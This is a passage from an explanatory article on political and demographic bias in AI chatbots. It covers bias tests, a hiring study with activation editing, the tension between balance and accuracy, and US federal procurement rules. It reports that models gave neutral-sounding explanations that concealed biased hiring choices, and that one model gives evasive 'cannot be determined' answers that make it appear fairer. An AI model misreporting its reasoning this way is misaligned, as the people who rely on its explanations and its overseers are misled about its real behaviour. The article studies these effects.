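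Outside researchers can correct some of this, and Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions so that they can rerun the test. *Poli-Bias* adds a baseline that would improve the company tests. Any two long answers differ somewhat, and without a baseline this ordinary inconsistency would have looked like political bias, so the researchers also measured the differences for pairs of fictional or uncontested countries. On their scale of 0 to 15, swapping countries in tension or conflict produced scores 0.50 to 2.11 points above that baseline, depending on the model.

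### Telling a model not to discriminate

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy, and it can reduce slant in conversation. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and users trusted those answers more.

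Instructions worked less well when models had to choose between people. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, a 2025 study of hiring, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave models CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender. The researchers tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In a simple setting, the models showed little bias.

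The researchers then made the task more realistic by naming the employer, adding a description of its culture from its careers page, or telling the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With the same instructions in place, interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Every model they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The models' explanations for their decisions sounded neutral, so an employer who read them would not have noticed the bias.

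Removing names would not have eliminated the bias either. When a CV mentioned an alumni group at Morehouse College, which has mostly Black students, models could infer the applicant's race and become biased. A campus political club on a CV could reveal the applicant's party in the same way.

### Correcting the model from inside

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal activity. For each layer, they found a direction that separated, for example, Black from white applicants, and set every applicant's position along it to the midpoint between the two groups:

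h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

Here h is the layer's list of numbers, u is the direction (with a length of 1) and b is the midpoint. If Black applicants averaged 2 along the direction and white applicants 4, the edit would move every applicant to 3. Tam's edit to the partisan direction in Llama set the position to zero instead. When the hiring researchers tried that, it badly degraded some models, and Gemma 3 could no longer give valid answers.

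The midpoint edit reduced the gap in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all, even though the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial examples. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5 per cent for two of the models and by 1 to 3.7 per cent for the Gemma 3 models. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so an employer could use it on an open-weight model but not on one available only as an online service.

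The experiment covered race and gender, not party. There is little evidence of party bias in hiring, though Karvonen and Marks cite a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues as documenting bias over applicants' political affiliations. Partisanship may also be harder to remove, since removing the partisan direction did not make Llama neutral. An applicant's party has little relevance to screening CVs, so the edit would be worth trying there. But removing information about party would probably make a chatbot less useful for answering questions about politics.

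### Equal, balanced or accurate?

All these remedies need a target, and people disagree about what it should be. A chatbot could apply the same rules to both sides, cover them equally favourably or report the facts as accurately as possible. It can often do all three, but not always.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check 20 claims from each of two parties, and that 10 of the first party's claims and 4 of the second's are false. A chatbot that applies the same standard to every claim will report 10 errors for one party and 4 for the other. Supporters of the first party may call this biased, and it may also count as bias on a test that scores chatbots by how similar their verdicts are for both sides. To report equal numbers, the chatbot would have to overlook six of the first party's errors or invent six for the second. It could instead give an argument for and against every claim, but then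 the false claims would look as credible as the true ones.

A small conflict of this kind appears in tests of other stereotypes. In one test that Anthropic uses, two people of different ages attend a book club, and the model must say who was forgetful. When the text does not reveal the answer, Mythos 5.1 correctly says so 100 per cent of the time. When the text does reveal it, the model is slightly more likely to reply "cannot be determined" if the right answer would confirm a stereotype. The effect is tiny, with a bias score of −0.91 per cent, but these wrong answers make the model appear fairer.

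Training a model for accuracy can also leave it politically biased. Reward models trained on factual material still favoured left-leaning statements, and it is hard to tell whether the facts or a flaw in the training caused this. *Poli-Bias* mostly avoids the problem by setting its invented conflicts in the future, where no historical record favours either country. Test designers can similarly use invented candidates or policies to test for party bias, but this leaves out the real disputes in which people most want a fair answer.

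### Is full neutrality possible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a 2025 position paper by Fisher and colleagues, argues that what counts as neutral depends on who is judging, and that training data, system design and interactions with users all introduce some slant. For example, a chatbot that gives equal space to two parties leaves out a third, and one that uses the official name of a law may be repeating a slogan.

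The paper uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and proposes eight ways to approximate it. A chatbot can decline to answer, present several reasonable views or be open about its own slant. A developer can apply such a policy across the whole system, and a society can try to ensure that people can choose from a range of models. Each approach has a drawback. Refusal withholds help, and OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias. A range of models with different slants protects the public from one dominant view, but people might choose the chatbot that agrees with them.

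The argument is convincing for slant, but it matters much less for hostility. A developer can stop a chatbot from calling one party's voters "sheep", or from marking down applicants who campaigned for that party, without deciding what a neutral answer on immigration would be. People on both sides could recognise these as faults even if they disagreed on every policy.

### The US rules on "woke AI"

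President Trump's executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means being nonpartisan and not favouring what the order calls ideological dogmas. The order does not cover the private market, where it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

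The order's definition of neutrality is disputable. The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025) describes diversity, equity and inclusion as among the most "pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies it opposes, and names no comparable right-wing idea in that passage. A model that followed the order by avoiding one side's concepts would become less neutral by most other definitions.

Companies also did not know how to comply, Axios reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) when OpenAI released its test. Vought's December 2025 memorandum directed companies seeking federal contracts to measure and disclose political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies.

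Hickok (2026) objected that the guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts. The first objection is serious, because a company that chooses its own definition, questions and judge has a lot of control over its score. An independent test would be better, but it would also give whoever ran it some power over what chatbots say about politics.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a standard contract clause on AI. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had objected to the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles".

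The final version is softer. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the GSA removed most mentions of those principles, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively, and must tell the government within seven days of any change that materially increases bias. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a departure from the GSA's normal regulations. A formal rule is still to come, with another round of public comment.

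The Pentagon has followed the order more closely. In its guidance of 20 October 2026, it says compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory and provides model contract language that each part of the department can adapt to the risk of a purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The GSA's change of wording matters more for unintended bias than its softer tone suggests. The order bans only intentional partisan judgments. The new clause requires effort from developers and lets the government run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", regardless of the developer's intent. The government can also add any other factors and suspend a model at any time. It could use these powers against a chatbot that disparages one party's voters, or against one whose accurate answers displease the administration.
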